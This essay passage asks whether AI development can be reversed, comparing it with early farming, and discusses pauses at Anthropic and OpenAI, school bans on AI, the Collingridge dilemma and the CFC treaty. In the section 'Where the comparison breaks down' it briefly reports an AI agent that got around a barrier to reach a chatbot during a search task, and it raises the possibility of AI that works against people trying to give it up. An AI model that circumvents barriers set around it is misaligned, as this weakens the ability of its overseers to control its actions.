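| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to help build its successors | 14 days | 13% |
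| Anthropic's training delay | First stage of training its next model | At least 6 weeks | 38% |
| Waiting period Amodei recommended | Use of a new frontier model to help build its successors | 60–90 days | 55–82% |

The last column overstates how much progress each measure prevents, because rivals carry on and the company's own researchers continue with other work.

A farmer who leaves a field fallow for a year to get better harvests later has not given up farming. OpenAI's pause was similar, because the company stopped training, improved its security and started again. A waiting period also removes nothing that people already use. At best it delays the point where going back becomes impractical, which gives people more time to choose.

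The school bans come closer to a reversal, which can be partial. Many students had been using AI, and the districts want them to do without it. The people of Çatalhöyük were similarly selective, herding sheep and goats for centuries while still hunting wild cattle. But the bans are only a few months old. They would be a partial reversal if students stopped using AI, learned well without it and kept this up for years.

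Schools also have less to lose than companies from banning AI, because a teacher sets an essay so that the student will learn by writing it, whereas a firm wants the finished report. A successful ban in schools would therefore be weak evidence that an employer could ban AI too.

Real abandonment would mean that an organisation that had relied on AI chose to give it up for good and kept operating without it. None of these measures meets that standard, but they show that people can still interrupt AI development and limit AI's use, as most villagers could with farming in its first few thousand years.

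### A series of choices, or a choice that runs out?

On the optimistic reading, people adopt a technology through many separate decisions and can decide differently each time. Graeber and Wengrow see early farming in much this way. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a small example. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

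On the cautionary reading, people do make real decisions, but those decisions can be expected to add up to something nobody chose. Families in southwest Asia decided each year how much to sow. Most of those decisions were probably sensible, yet the families' descendants could not live without crops. Early farmers could also stop, so on this view it is no reassurance that people can stop using AI in its early period.

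In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such a period is easy to waste, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

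Early farming is an extreme case of the dilemma. Population growth did more than anything else to prevent a return to foraging, but it was too slow for any villager to notice, and nobody could have known that it would matter.

People at least have warnings about AI, and organisations such as METR try to measure how fast it is changing. But much of the relevant knowledge stays inside the companies. The public cannot see most of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but announced this only about three weeks later. The people best placed to notice that a period of choice was ending would often have the most to gain from carrying on.

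Collingridge advised people to keep control of technology by preferring technologies that are easy to correct and by keeping alternatives in working order. This advice is a better defence of school bans and waiting periods than calling them reversals. A student who learns to write unaided keeps an alternative available, even if the ban does not last.

People have also given up entrenched technologies. Refrigerators and spray cans once relied on chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 countries signed a treaty to phase them out, and industry replaced them. Substitutes already existed or could soon be developed, and the treaty bound competitors to the same rules. AI has far more uses, and no substitute does everything it does, so this precedent applies better to particular uses of AI than to AI as a whole.

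### Where the comparison breaks down

Wheat was demanding to grow, but it had no goals and never acted to stop people from giving it up. AI agents can act on goals, and the one that reached a chatbot in September found a way around a barrier when the direct route failed. It was trying to finish a search task, and nothing suggests that it was resisting control. Still, the farming record has no case of people trying to give up a technology that could work against them.

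Rulers are a closer parallel to value lock-in than crops are, because rulers had goals and tried to keep farmers in place. Their states fell, but if the argument for value lock-in is right, AI could remove the causes.

The surviving record is also biased in more than one direction. Mobile foragers leave little behind, so archaeologists have probably missed many small groups who gave up farming. They would also miss anything as short as the pauses and bans of 2026, because radiocarbon dates usually cannot separate one decade from the next. The farming reversals we know about lasted for generations, but chatbots have been widely used for only four years, so no reversal in AI could have lasted that long yet.

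Other errors make reversals look more common than they were, such as mistaking a replacement like the one on Gotland for a reversal. Graeber and Wengrow also selected cases that supported their argument, as Diamond and Harari did. Nobody has drawn a random sample of early farming communities and counted how many gave up farming, so we cannot say how often reversal happened even in farming.

Estimating how often major technologies become permanent is harder still. If we know nothing about this rate at first, we can treat every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Once we learn that farming became permanent for humanity, the probability that the true rate is below *x* becomes *x*². The middle 95 per cent of the probability then lies between rates of about 16 and 99 per cent, so this one case rules out very little.

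Counting regions instead of humanity as a whole gives more cases, but they are still poor evidence about AI. Farming began independently in at least eleven regions, all of which are agricultural today, so the same calculation gives a range of about 74 to nearly 100 per cent. But it treats the regions as independent, and farmers from some of them conquered or settled others. All eleven are also cases of farming, which is a very different technology from AI.
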